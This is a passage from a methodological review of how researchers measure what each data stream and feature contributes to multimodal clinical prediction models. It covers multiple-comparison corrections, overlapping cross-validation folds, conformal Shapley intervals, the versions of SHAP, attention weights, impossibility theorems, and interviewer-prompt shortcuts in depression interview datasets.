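| Voice and text | 0.735 | −0.005 | 0.264 | 0.527 |
| All three | 0.741 | +0.001 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Voice and face | 0.402 | −0.339 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Voice | 0.386 | −0.355 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Face | 0.381 | −0.359 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The six comparisons need an adjustment because each one adds another chance of a false positive. With six independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 26%. The Holm method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five, and so on. Here the three combinations without text have the smallest p-values, so theirs are multiplied by six, five and four. The remaining p-values become 0.165 × 3, 0.264 × 2 and 0.910 × 1, which match the table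 up to rounding. If an adjusted value were smaller than the one before it, the method would raise it to match.

Holm's method can't repair p-values that were too small to begin with, and those from repeated cross-validation usually are. The t-test treats the 25 folds as 25 separate experiments. In fact every repeat uses the same 29 people, and any two training sets within a repeat share three quarters of their members. If the results of any two folds have a correlation of ρ, the t-test with k folds underestimates the standard error by this factor:

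√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

A common rule of thumb sets ρ to the share of the data held out for testing, here 0.2. With 25 folds, the true standard error is then about 2.7 times the one used in the t-test. Noguchi and colleagues acknowledge that their folds aren't independent. They also bootstrap over the 29 people. The full model's macro-F1 on the pooled predictions is 0.772, with an interval from 0.697 to 0.817. Resampling people is right, since one person's clips resemble each other, but the paper reports an interval for each model separately, not for the difference between two models.

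A model without text loses more than 0.33, which is large enough to hold up under any reasonable correction, including widening the standard errors by a factor of 2.7. The labels may partly explain the large drop, because the psychiatrists said afterwards that they had relied mainly on what people said to judge whether anything was wrong.

The small effect is no longer significant after allowing for correlation between folds. Noguchi and colleagues looked for situations in which voice helps and found one, very short replies from people who weren't healthy. Adding voice to text there raised macro-F1 by 0.030, with t = 2.34 and p = 0.032 over the 18 folds with enough data. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between folds, t falls to 1.0 and p rises to about 0.33. The researchers had also divided the clips into six groups and compared three models with text alone in each. They reasonably call the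 result exploratory and say it needs replication. However, they equate the gain with about two more correct clips per person. The group contains 77 clips from 13 people, so an improvement of 0.03 is closer to two clips in total.

Concluding that voice and face add nothing would be equally wrong because, as Noguchi and colleagues point out, failing to find a difference doesn't demonstrate equivalence. To demonstrate equivalence, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. By the ordinary t-test, the true gain from adding both streams to text could be as much as 0.01, or about 0.025 with the correction for overlapping folds.

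### Ranking by the low end of an interval

Some researchers build uncertainty into the ranking. *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (Hallmen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used text, audio and video from 106 therapy sessions with 88 patients to predict nine questionnaire scores. The researchers measured the correlation between predicted and actual scores in each of five folds, then ranked the models by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which for five folds is the mean minus 1.24 standard deviations.

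| Streams | Mean correlation | Standard deviation | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.313 | 0.105 | 0.18 |
| Audio and text | 0.337 | 0.073 | 0.25 |
| Video and text | 0.392 | 0.092 | 0.28 |
| All three | 0.406 | 0.077 | 0.31 |

This rule can reverse a ranking. For the therapist's rating of the patient's negative emotions, automatic features had a mean correlation of 0.403 and a standard deviation of 0.142. Adding human observers' emotion ratings lowered the mean to 0.314 and the standard deviation to 0.045. The lower end is 0.23 without the observers' ratings and 0.26 with them, so the version that includes them ranks higher despite its lower mean.

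Preferring consistent results is sensible for a clinic that will use only one model, but it is harder to defend as a way to measure what a stream contributes. A standard deviation from five folds is a very rough estimate, so a model can rise in the ranking because its five results were close together by chance. The folds also overlap here, and with ρ = 0.2 the intervals should be 1.5 times as wide.

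The larger problem is that the study used the same folds to choose its best configurations and to score them. It trained about 380,000 configurations in its first three steps, varying the features, the type of model, the smoothing and the part of the session. A single configuration for all nine questionnaires reached an average correlation of 0.281, and choosing the best configuration for each questionnaire raised it to 0.406. Some of that gain is probably real, since different questionnaires measure different things, but some may come from picking configurations that happened to do well on those folds.

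If someone tested 1,000 independent configurations with no predictive value on 106 sessions, the best would be expected to reach a correlation of about 0.3 by chance. Hallmen's configurations overlap heavily, so the effect is smaller there, but it may not be equal for all streams. Combinations of streams offer many more feature sets than text, which has a sentiment score and an embedding, so they have more chances of a lucky result. Hallmen and colleagues warn that ranking by the lower end doesn't remove this optimism and that only external validation can fully resolve it. An easier improvement is nested cross-validation, which chooses the configuration within each training set and uses each test fold only once.

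### Conformal Shapley intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* uses conformal inference to construct an interval for a stream's value in the next patient. A confidence interval for the average doesn't measure how much that value varies from patient to patient.

Suppose a researcher has calculated the Shapley value of the voice for each of 99 patients. If the next patient comes from the same population, their value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling between the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest of the 99 values, whatever the shape of the distribution.

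The full method works as follows:

1. Split the patients into two equal halves.
2. On the first half, train a model for every combination of streams.
3. For each patient in the second half, measure how much each combination reduces the prediction error compared with using no streams, and calculate that patient's Shapley values.
4. Fit two curves that predict a low and a high quantile of these values from the patient's characteristics.
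5. For a new patient, read the interval off the two curves.

The fourth step lets the interval's width vary with the kind of patient. The interval is guaranteed to contain the new patient's Shapley value with roughly the chosen probability, both overall and on average within the groups that the curves can represent. The proven bound is somewhat lower than the chosen probability, and the difference depends on how strongly the method smooths the curves. The guarantee holds only if the new patient comes from the same population, or from one with a different mix of patients but the same relation between streams and outcome, which may well not be the case at a new hospital.

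The guarantee also applies only to fixed trained models, so it doesn't cover a change of seed or training data. The intervals don't shrink to zero width as the sample grows, because patients differ. Two streams can have widely overlapping intervals even when one is clearly more useful on average, so the intervals are a poor test of a ranking by average usefulness.

The paper applies the method to 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, predicting a cognitive score from scans of the proteins amyloid-β and tau and MRI measurements of cortical thickness. It then tests whether each data type matters within subgroups. Tau (p = 0.014) and MRI (p = 0.0002) were significant for women but amyloid-β was not, and none of the three was significant for men. The paper links this to known sex differences in how the disease progresses.

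That reading goes too far. The results table reports 36 tests with no correction for multiple comparisons. The test also treats points on a fitted curve as independent observations, which overstates how consistent the patients are. Several p-values, including those for tau and MRI in men, are 1.00, which in a one-sided test means the estimated contribution was well below zero. Those streams seem to have made predictions worse, possibly because the models were trained on only about 175 people and overfitted. A significant result in women and a non-significant one in men also don't establish a difference between the sexes, which would need a direct test.

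### Adding text at two hospitals

Resampling patients from one hospital can't show whether the ranking holds at another. *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* (Chen, Bian and Li, 2026) tested a model at two sites. The model uses 16 laboratory results and text to predict which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop kidney injury. The data cover 1,000 patients from a US intensive care database and 400 from a hospital in Shandong, China. Half the patients at each site had kidney injury.

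| Training data | Patients scored | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, numbers and text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | US | 0.8160 | 0.8920 | 0.076 |
| US | Shandong | 0.7374 | 0.7485 | 0.011 |
| Both | US | 0.7787 | 0.8140 | 0.035 |
| Both | Shandong | 0.7982 | 0.8748 | 0.077 |

When the researchers trained on US data alone, adding text raised AUROC by 0.076 at the US site and by 0.011 in Shandong. In Shandong, the model with text classified two more patients correctly out of 400. The standard error of a single AUROC of about 0.75 in a sample like this is 0.024, so the gain in Shandong could easily be zero. Text alone performed at chance there, with an AUROC of 0.504.

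The US figures include the 800 patients on whom the models trained, so the comparison doesn't establish that text is valuable in one hospital and useless in the other. The full model scored 0.907 on those patients and 0.827 on the 200 held out. Some of the drop between hospitals is therefore a drop between training patients and new ones. The researchers also chose the version of the model that did best on the 200 held-out patients. Without a separate held-out score for the numbers-only model, nobody can calculate how much of the 0.076 would remain with new patients. The results from joint training have the same flaw, which may be why text looks so useful in Shandong once patients from there are in the training data.

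Chen, Bian and Li use software to fill in a fixed text template with 17 recorded facts, such as age, severity scores and whether the patient has diabetes, so the wording is the same everywhere. They suggest that text transfers badly because hospitals and languages differ in how they document care, which would be plausible for doctors' notes. For this template, more likely explanations are differences in the patients, differences in how each hospital records these facts, or overfitting by a large language model.

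A cleaner study would finalize the models using only US data, then compare them on held-out US patients and on Shandong patients, and report a paired interval for the gain at each site. Showing that the gain differs between sites would also require an interval for the difference between the two gains.

### Equally accurate models that use different streams

A ranking can be precise for one model but not hold for another that is just as good. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) quantifies this problem with model class reliance. It measures a model's reliance on an input by how much the model's error grows when that input is shuffled. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of a good reference model's.

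A stream's measured importance can vary widely among models that predict almost equally well. For example, two standardised streams, A and B, might have a correlation of 0.9, and the best linear model might give each a weight of 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.50. Among models whose weights add up to 1 and whose error is at most 0.51, the weight on A ranges from 0.28 to 0.72. Shuffling A raises the error by 0.17 in the model with the lowest weight on A and by 1.01 in the model with the highest, a sixfold difference. Few clinical test sets are large enough to tell these two models apart by accuracy.

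If even the lowest value in the range is high, every good model of that type relies on the stream. If the lowest value is near zero, a model can perform well without it, and a high score in one model may be due only to the random seed.

In Zheng and colleagues' results, three models with different inputs are equally accurate on the 47 test patients. The Llama version with all streams, the Qwen3 version without audio and the Qwen3 version without video each make three false alarms. On the same interviews, the model in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* learned to give the audio a weight of exactly zero and used the transcript and the timing of the conversation.

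The presenteeism study is better evidence because it has more data. The model using text alone and the model using all three streams gave the same answer for 1,703 of the 1,768 clips. A company choosing between them on accuracy could pick either, and an ablation would then describe only the model it picked, not presenteeism itself.

A researcher can roughly estimate the range by training models with several designs and seeds, keeping those whose performance is within a tolerance chosen in advance, and shuffling each stream in every model kept. This gives only a lower bound on the range's width, because ordinary training isn't designed to find the models that rely on a stream most or least. Calculating the true range requires searching for those models directly, which is feasible for linear models but hard for neural networks.

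### Agreement between methods in CERD

Some rankings are more stable than this. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, compared three ways of scoring four streams on two datasets. The first has 2,116 people who are cognitively normal or have mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The second has 3,000 adolescents grouped by the severity of their attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms.

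One set of scores comes from CERD itself, a network that makes separate predictions from each stream, each pair of streams and all streams together. It takes a weighted sum of these predictions and divides the credit for each one equally among the streams used to make it. The second method calculates Shapley values from the performance of a simple neural network, and the third calculates them from the predictions of a set of decision trees. All three methods ranked MRI first for Alzheimer's disease. For ADHD, they all ranked behaviour and environment first, and cognition and health second.

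This agreement is evidence of stability. If each method had picked its first stream at random, the chance of all three agreeing on both datasets would have been 1 in 256. The models also differ in design and the scores measure different things, so a quirk of one network or formula can't explain the agreement. The result fits the presenteeism study, in which text was far ahead of voice and face by any test. A dominant stream is often easy to identify, even when the order of the others is mostly noise.

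The three methods agree, but they all used the same people and the same prepared data, so a flaw in either would affect all three. MRI's first place is a little surprising, because doctors diagnose Alzheimer's disease partly from cognitive tests, and the clinical stream contains 4,189 variables of this kind. If preparing the data had weakened that stream, all three methods would have underrated it.

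CERD's own scores also don't fully separate the data streams, because the network mixes information between them before it makes the individual predictions. Its "MRI" prediction may therefore draw partly on clinical data. The scores also change with the data available for a patient. When Wan and colleagues hid the genetic data in the Alzheimer's study and let the network reconstruct them from the other streams, the contribution of genetics fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. A ranking from patients with complete records may therefore not apply to a clinic where many records are incomplete.

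## Measuring the contribution of individual features within a stream

Clinicians often want more detail than a ranking of streams. If a depression model relies on the voice, they may ask whether it responds to long pauses or to flat pitch. Researchers usually use SHAP, integrated gradients or attention weights to divide a prediction among the features. SHAP and integrated gradients compare each patient with a reference, such as the average patient, so the credit a feature gets can change greatly with the choice of reference.

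### SHAP with two features

SHAP applies the Shapley formula to features instead of streams, and to one patient's prediction instead of the model's performance. Here v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. When S is empty, v(S) is the average output for a reference group, usually the training patients. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and that average.

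Suppose the clinic predicts a depression score from two voice features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

predicted score = 8 + 3 × pause length + 1 × pitch flatness

One patient has a pause length of 1 and a pitch flatness of 2, so the model predicts 13, five points above the average of 8.

The simplest version of SHAP fills in a missing feature with values from the reference group, regardless of the patient's other features. For a linear model, feature i gets βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times the patient's value minus the reference mean, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Pause length gets 3 × 1 = 3 points and pitch flatness gets 1 × 2 = 2.

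Now suppose that people who pause for longer also tend to speak more flatly, with a correlation of 0.8. Conditional SHAP uses this correlation to estimate the missing feature. From the pause length of 1, it estimates a pitch flatness of 0.8, and from the pitch flatness of 2, it estimates a pause length of 1.6.

| Features given | v(S), ignoring the correlation | v(S), using the correlation |
|---|---|---|
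| None | 8 | 8 |
| Pause length | 11 | 11.8 |
| Pitch flatness | 10 | 14.8 |
| Both | 13 | 13 |

In the right-hand column, pause length adds 3.8 points when it comes first and subtracts 1.8 when it comes second, an average of 1. Pitch flatness adds 6.8 points when it comes first and 1.2 when it comes second, an average of 4. The ranking has reversed, although the model and the patient are the same. Pause length gets less credit because this patient's pauses, while longer than average, are shorter than expected for someone who speaks so flatly.

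The choice of reference group matters too. Suppose half the clinic's patients are depressed, and both features average 0.5 in that half and −0.5 in the other.

| Reference | Starting score | Pause length | Pitch flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Patients without depression | 6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Patients with depression | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All patients, using the correlation | 8 | 1 | 4 |

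Each row adds up to 13, so a statement like "long pauses raised the score by three points" is incomplete unless it specifies the comparison.

### Credit for a feature the model doesn't use

If the clinic's model gave pitch flatness a weight of zero, it would predict 11 for this patient. The simple version of SHAP would credit all three of the points above average to pause length. Conditional SHAP would credit 0.6 to pause length and 2.4 to pitch flatness, even though changing pitch flatness could not change the prediction.

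Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with features in the model. The simple version, called interventional or marginal SHAP, gave it none.

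*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about which version is better. Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one, like shuffling, tests the model on combinations of features that never occur.

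Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional rankings depends on the purpose. In one test, they ranked the features behind loan applicants' predicted risk of default, then set the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

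*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) similarly recommends marginal (interventional) SHAP for explaining a model and conditional SHAP for exploring the data. In terms of the four claims, marginal SHAP is better evidence of reliance, and conditional SHAP is closer to evidence of information. If a clinical paper reports "SHAP values" without specifying the version, readers cannot tell which claim the numbers support.

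### Integrated gradients and attention weights

Integrated gradients compares the patient with a single reference input, called the baseline. It moves from the baseline to the patient in a straight line, changing all features together, and measures the model's slope along the way:

contribution of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average slope of the output with respect to feature j

Here xⱼ is the patient's value and bⱼ is the baseline's. The contributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the patient and the baseline. For the linear model above, with the average patient as the baseline, the contributions are again 3 and 2.

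Integrated gradients and SHAP can assign credit differently when features interact. If the output is x × y² and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives y two thirds of the credit, while SHAP with the same baseline splits it equally between x and y.

The baseline is often a row of zeros. If the features are standardised, this represents the average patient, so heart rate variability gets zero attribution for a patient whose value is exactly average, however strongly the model responds to that feature. If heart rate variability were left in milliseconds, zero would mean a perfectly regular heartbeat, which is far outside the normal range, and the feature would get a substantial attribution for nearly every patient.

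Attention weights are computed without a reference input. In a network with attention, each step takes a weighted average of several representations, using positive weights that sum to 1. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is important, though researchers often treat it that way. Because the weights are always positive, they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Later layers may also ignore a representation that received a large weight, and that representation may already be a mixture of many features.

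Wu and Lin (2026) compared attention with ablation in a model that recognises sentiment in Chinese video clips. On average, text received 0.41 of the attention, the image 0.36 and audio 0.23. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 70.14% to 67.54%, and removing audio caused a comparable drop, although audio received much less attention. Wu and Lin call attention weights "only an indirect indicator of importance" and plan to use SHAP or integrated gradients in future work.

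### Adding features up into a stream score

Researchers often turn feature contributions into a stream score by taking their absolute values and adding them up. This favours streams with many features.

Suppose the clinic's model has 88 acoustic features and three eye-movement features. For a typical patient, each acoustic feature raises or lowers the predicted score by 0.05 points, and each eye-movement feature by 0.8 points.

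| Stream score | Voice | Eye movement |
|---|---|---|
| Total of absolute values | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Average absolute value per feature | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Typical net effect, if directions are random | 0.47 | 1.39 |

By the total, voice is almost twice as important as eye movement. But if the features push the prediction up or down at random, most of the acoustic contributions cancel out, and eye movement shifts the prediction about three times as far as voice does. The total does not account for this cancellation, and neither does Gapp and colleagues' occlusion measure. Even 88 features of pure noise would have a positive total if the model had fitted some of the noise.

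Averaging per feature creates the opposite problem, because it can understate the contribution of a stream with many features. If all 88 acoustic features measured nearly the same thing and pushed the prediction in the same direction, voice would move it by the full 4.4 points, yet the average would still be 0.05. A researcher could also halve the average for eye movement by adding three useless features to that stream.

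Pollard and Wray (2025) report both scores in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, a study of models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They estimated a Shapley value for every video frame and every word, then calculated each stream's share of the total and its share when each stream's values are averaged instead of summed. They also masked each stream and measured accuracy. The table gives the results for two of their six models on 50 questions. The word counts are averages.

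| Model | Stream | Features | Share by total | Share by average | Change in correct answers when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | Video | 10 frames | 0.20 | 0.51 | −7 |
| InternVideo | Question | 24 words | 0.36 | 0.36 | +3 |
| InternVideo | Answer choices | 109 words | 0.44 | 0.13 | −9 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | Video | 180 frames | 0.30 | 0.14 | −13 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | Question | 24 words | 0.14 | 0.40 | −3 |
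| VideoLLaMA3 | Answer choices | 109 words | 0.56 | 0.46 | −24 |

For InternVideo, video ranks last by total score, first by average score, and second by masking. For VideoLLaMA3, the total score gives the same order as masking, but the average score is much higher for the question than for the video, even though masking the video loses ten more correct answers than masking the question.

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse video, partly on the grounds that individual frames contribute so little. The masking results suggest caution about this argument for models with many frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the measured contribution is split among them, and each can have a small value even when the video as a whole is essential.

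The number of inputs may also distort Wu and Lin's attention shares. Text has the largest share, 0.41, but it supplies two of the four representations that enter their fusion step, so an even spread would give it 0.50.

To get a better stream score, the researcher adds up the signed contributions within the stream for each patient, takes the absolute value of each sum, and averages these values over patients. With interventional SHAP and a linear model, the signed sum equals the value SHAP would give the stream if it treated the stream as a single feature.

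When streams interact, the Shapley values of a stream's features may not add up to the Shapley value of the whole stream. Suppose the output is the product of one eye feature and two voice features, with a baseline of zero. Each feature gets a third of the credit, so voice gets two thirds in total, but treating each stream as one unit gives them half each. Researchers who want to compare streams should therefore calculate Shapley values for whole streams and use feature scores only to compare features within a stream.

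### Heatmaps and whole-scan Shapley values

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) tested whether adding up feature scores ranks the inputs correctly. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, they trained a network to distinguish lower-grade from high-grade brain tumours using four types of MRI scan. They then applied 16 heatmap methods, which give every point in a scan a contribution score.

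For each heatmap, they added up the positive scores within each type of scan to rank the types, then used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with the one given by Shapley values for whole scans. Four types of scan make six pairs, so a tau of 0.67 means that five pairs are in the same order. Three of the 16 methods, including one version of SHAP, produced the same heatmap for every type of scan, so their heatmaps gave no ranking.

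In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained another network on synthetic tumours and confirmed that its predictions followed the tumour on one type of scan. They then measured how much of each method's heatmap for that scan lay inside the tumour. The table gives averages for seven of the methods.

| Method | Agreement on scan ranking (tau) | Share of heatmap inside the tumour |
|---|---|---|
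| Input × gradient | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Feature ablation | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Most methods ranked the scans reasonably well, but even the best one placed only about half of its attribution inside the tumour. A heatmap can therefore show fairly reliably which scan the network used, but it is a poor guide to which parts of that scan it used.

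The rankings also varied widely between patients. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between patients, because Jin and colleagues compared every patient's heatmap with a single ranking for the whole test set. Their test was also easier in one respect than comparing voice with eye movement, because all four scans have the same number of points, so none could gain an advantage just by having more.

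Doctors' impressions were a poor substitute for such tests. Six neurosurgeons who rated how well the heatmaps matched their clinical judgement agreed only slightly with each other. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume the heatmap showed how the model had reached its prediction, and accepted or rejected the prediction on that basis.

### Learned weights and integrated gradients in PiCME

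A later clinical comparison at first looked more favourable. In *PiCME*, Golovanevsky, Mahableshwarkar and colleagues (2025) used five streams of hospital data to predict death in hospital and identify which of 25 conditions a patient had. They pre-trained networks on all 26 combinations of two to five streams. During pre-training, the network learned a weight for each stream. For the five-stream case, they compared these weights with integrated gradients.

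The last column below comes from their ablation results for predicting death. It shows how many percentage points of AUROC their best five-stream model lost when they retrained it without the stream. They did not test that model without either kind of text.

| Stream | Learned weight | Integrated gradients, death | Integrated gradients, conditions | AUROC lost, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.297 | 0.264 | 0.336 | – |
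| Radiology reports | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.122 | – |
| Demographics | 0.187 | 0.237 | 0.250 | 3.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.207 | 3.2 |
| Vital signs and laboratory results over time | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 14.1 |

For predicting death, the learned weights and integrated gradients rank the streams in the same order. For identifying conditions, radiology reports drop from second to fourth, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that the two measures align.

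Vital signs and laboratory results rank last on both measures, but in the ablation, leaving them out lowers performance more than four times as much as leaving out demographics or X-rays. The drop is also large compared with the standard deviations across ten training runs, which were 2.8 points with all five streams and 7.5 points without this stream.

One reason is that the measures were taken on different models. Golovanevsky and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a classifier that uses the pre-trained representations. Such a classifier does slightly better without the vital signs and laboratory results (AUROC 62.98%) than with them (61.44%). Their best model, which learns its representations during training for the task, seems to benefit much more from this stream.

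The learned weights also reflect how easily each stream can be matched to the others, which is different from how useful it is for prediction. Pre-training makes the representations of a patient's streams resemble each other by minimising a weighted sum of matching errors, and the network can lower that sum by giving more weight to streams that are easy to match. The time-based measurements were hard to match with the others, which could explain their low weight even if they predict death well. Integrated gradients was applied to representations shaped by the same pre-training, so its agreement with the learned weights is only weak confirmation of either measure.

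### Why explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods commonly disagree outside medicine too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

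For a neural network that used seven features of each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse for news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

Agreement also depends on how it is measured. Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher agreement when they counted how many of the top five features two methods shared. But with only seven features, two random sets of five always share at least 60% of their members, and 71% on average.

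Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A plain gradient measures how quickly the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Integrated gradients assigns each feature a share of the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. In the clinic's linear model, pause length always has a gradient of 3, but its contribution is 0 for a patient with average pauses, and both numbers are correct. On the defendant data, the gradient agreed strongly with a smoothed version of itself, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with input × gradient, but methods from the first pair disagreed with methods from the second.

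Feature scores can be more reliable when the features are coarser. On photographs, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while integrated gradients and the smoothed gradient had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Because the two pairs are different methods, feature size may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits Jin and colleagues' finding that heatmaps were better at ranking whole scans than at locating tumours.

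When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. But this training produces a different model, and two methods can agree and both be wrong.

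### Limits proved for feature scores

Even a single, clearly defined method can't answer some of the questions that people ask of it. Suppose a clinician wants to know whether slightly longer fixations would raise or lower a patient's predicted risk. The average fixation length is 0, the patient's is 1, and there are two possible models:

- Model A: output = x
- Model B: output = 4x − 3x²

Both models output 0 for the average patient and 1 for this one. SHAP and integrated gradients therefore assign fixation length a contribution of 1 in both models when the average patient is the reference. But if fixation length rises to 1.1, model A's output rises to 1.1 and model B's falls to 0.77.

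Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method whose contributions add up to the difference from the reference and which, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, scores each feature by its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. For such methods, no rule for interpreting the contributions can guarantee better results than guessing about how the model responds to a change in one feature. The theorem applies under these conditions:

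- The feature is continuous. The result extends to features with more than a few distinct values.
- The reference includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Neural networks usually are, but linear models aren't.
- The user has only the contributions and no other knowledge that narrows down what the model could be.

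The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might work better on a particular clinical model. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on ten neural networks for each of eight standard datasets, none of which involved clinical prediction. They used each method to infer whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

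SHAP's arithmetic is still correct despite these results. The patient's prediction is five points above average, and the formula assigns three of those points to pause length. But it is a mistake to infer that shorter pauses would lower the score, or that a feature with a contribution near zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's survival result.

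They recommend testing such questions directly, by changing the feature and rerunning the model. This takes little computing time for a table of clinical features. The researcher can vary one patient's fixation length over a plausible range, hold everything else constant, and plot the predictions. Large changes can still create unrealistic patients when features are correlated.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of correlated features. When equally good models differ in how much they rely on each of these features, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and order every pair of features. The proof, which was checked by computer, assumes only that such models exist, whatever their type.

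A researcher can avoid the contradiction by reporting correlated features as a group instead of ranking them. In the two-feature example, the two versions of SHAP rank pause length and pitch flatness differently, but both assign the pair a combined five points above the average score.

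## Finding out what information in a stream the model used

When the clinic removes the voice recording from its depression screen, it removes pitch and pauses, but also room noise and any interviewer questions the microphone picked up. If performance falls, something in the recording helped the model, but it may not have been the clinical sign.

There are three other possibilities. The recording conditions or interview procedure may have differed between patients and controls. Clinicians may have left traces of their suspicions in the data. Or an input may be one of the measurements that determined the label.

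### Interviewer prompts in DAIC-WOZ

Zheng and colleagues used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 depression interviews. An animated character called Ellie asks the questions, and a person in another room controls her by choosing from 191 fixed prompts. The labels come from the participants' PHQ-8 scores. By 2024, several groups had added Ellie's prompts to their models as context and reported better results than with the participants' words alone.

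Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested whether Ellie's prompts alone were enough to detect depression. They trained a long-document transformer and a keyword-based graph network, each on either the participant's words or Ellie's. The last column shows the number of mistakes consistent with the published scores on 35 development interviews, 12 of them with depressed people.

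| Model | Words used | Macro-F1 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Participant's | 0.72 | 9 |
| Transformer | Ellie's | 0.84 | 5 |
| Graph network | Participant's | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie's | 0.88 | 4 |
| Both graph networks must agree to flag | Both | 0.90 | 3 |

Ellie's words are informative because her operator adapted them to the answers. Participants who reported a past diagnosis of depression would hear follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy. In one interview the researchers examined, the graph network used only the follow-ups, not the question about diagnosis. The transformer scored 0.84 with the second half of Ellie's prompts, where most of these questions occur, and 0.60 with the first half.

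The size of the effect is less certain. Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz (2025), in *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning*, point out that the 0.90 comes from validation data and not from a held-out test set. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, later ran similar models on the 47 test interviews. These are the macro-F1 scores:

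| Model | Words used | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Participant's | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Transformer | Ellie's | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Graph network | Participant's | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph network | Ellie's | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On the test interviews, the transformer did much worse with Ellie's words than with the participant's. The graph network still did slightly better with Ellie's, but both versions of it scored 0.26 lower than on the 35 development interviews, probably because the researchers had used those interviews to choose the settings. The shortcut is real, but the 2024 scores exaggerate how well it works on new people.

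Watawana and colleagues found a much larger effect in ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls. The transformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. The researchers attribute this to the interviewer's questions, but some of the 0.98 could come from pauses or background noise, because they treated all the audio between the participant's turns as the interviewer's and transcribed it with software. In an English dataset that they processed the same way, one interviewer turn reads "Thanks for watching!", which looks like a transcription error.

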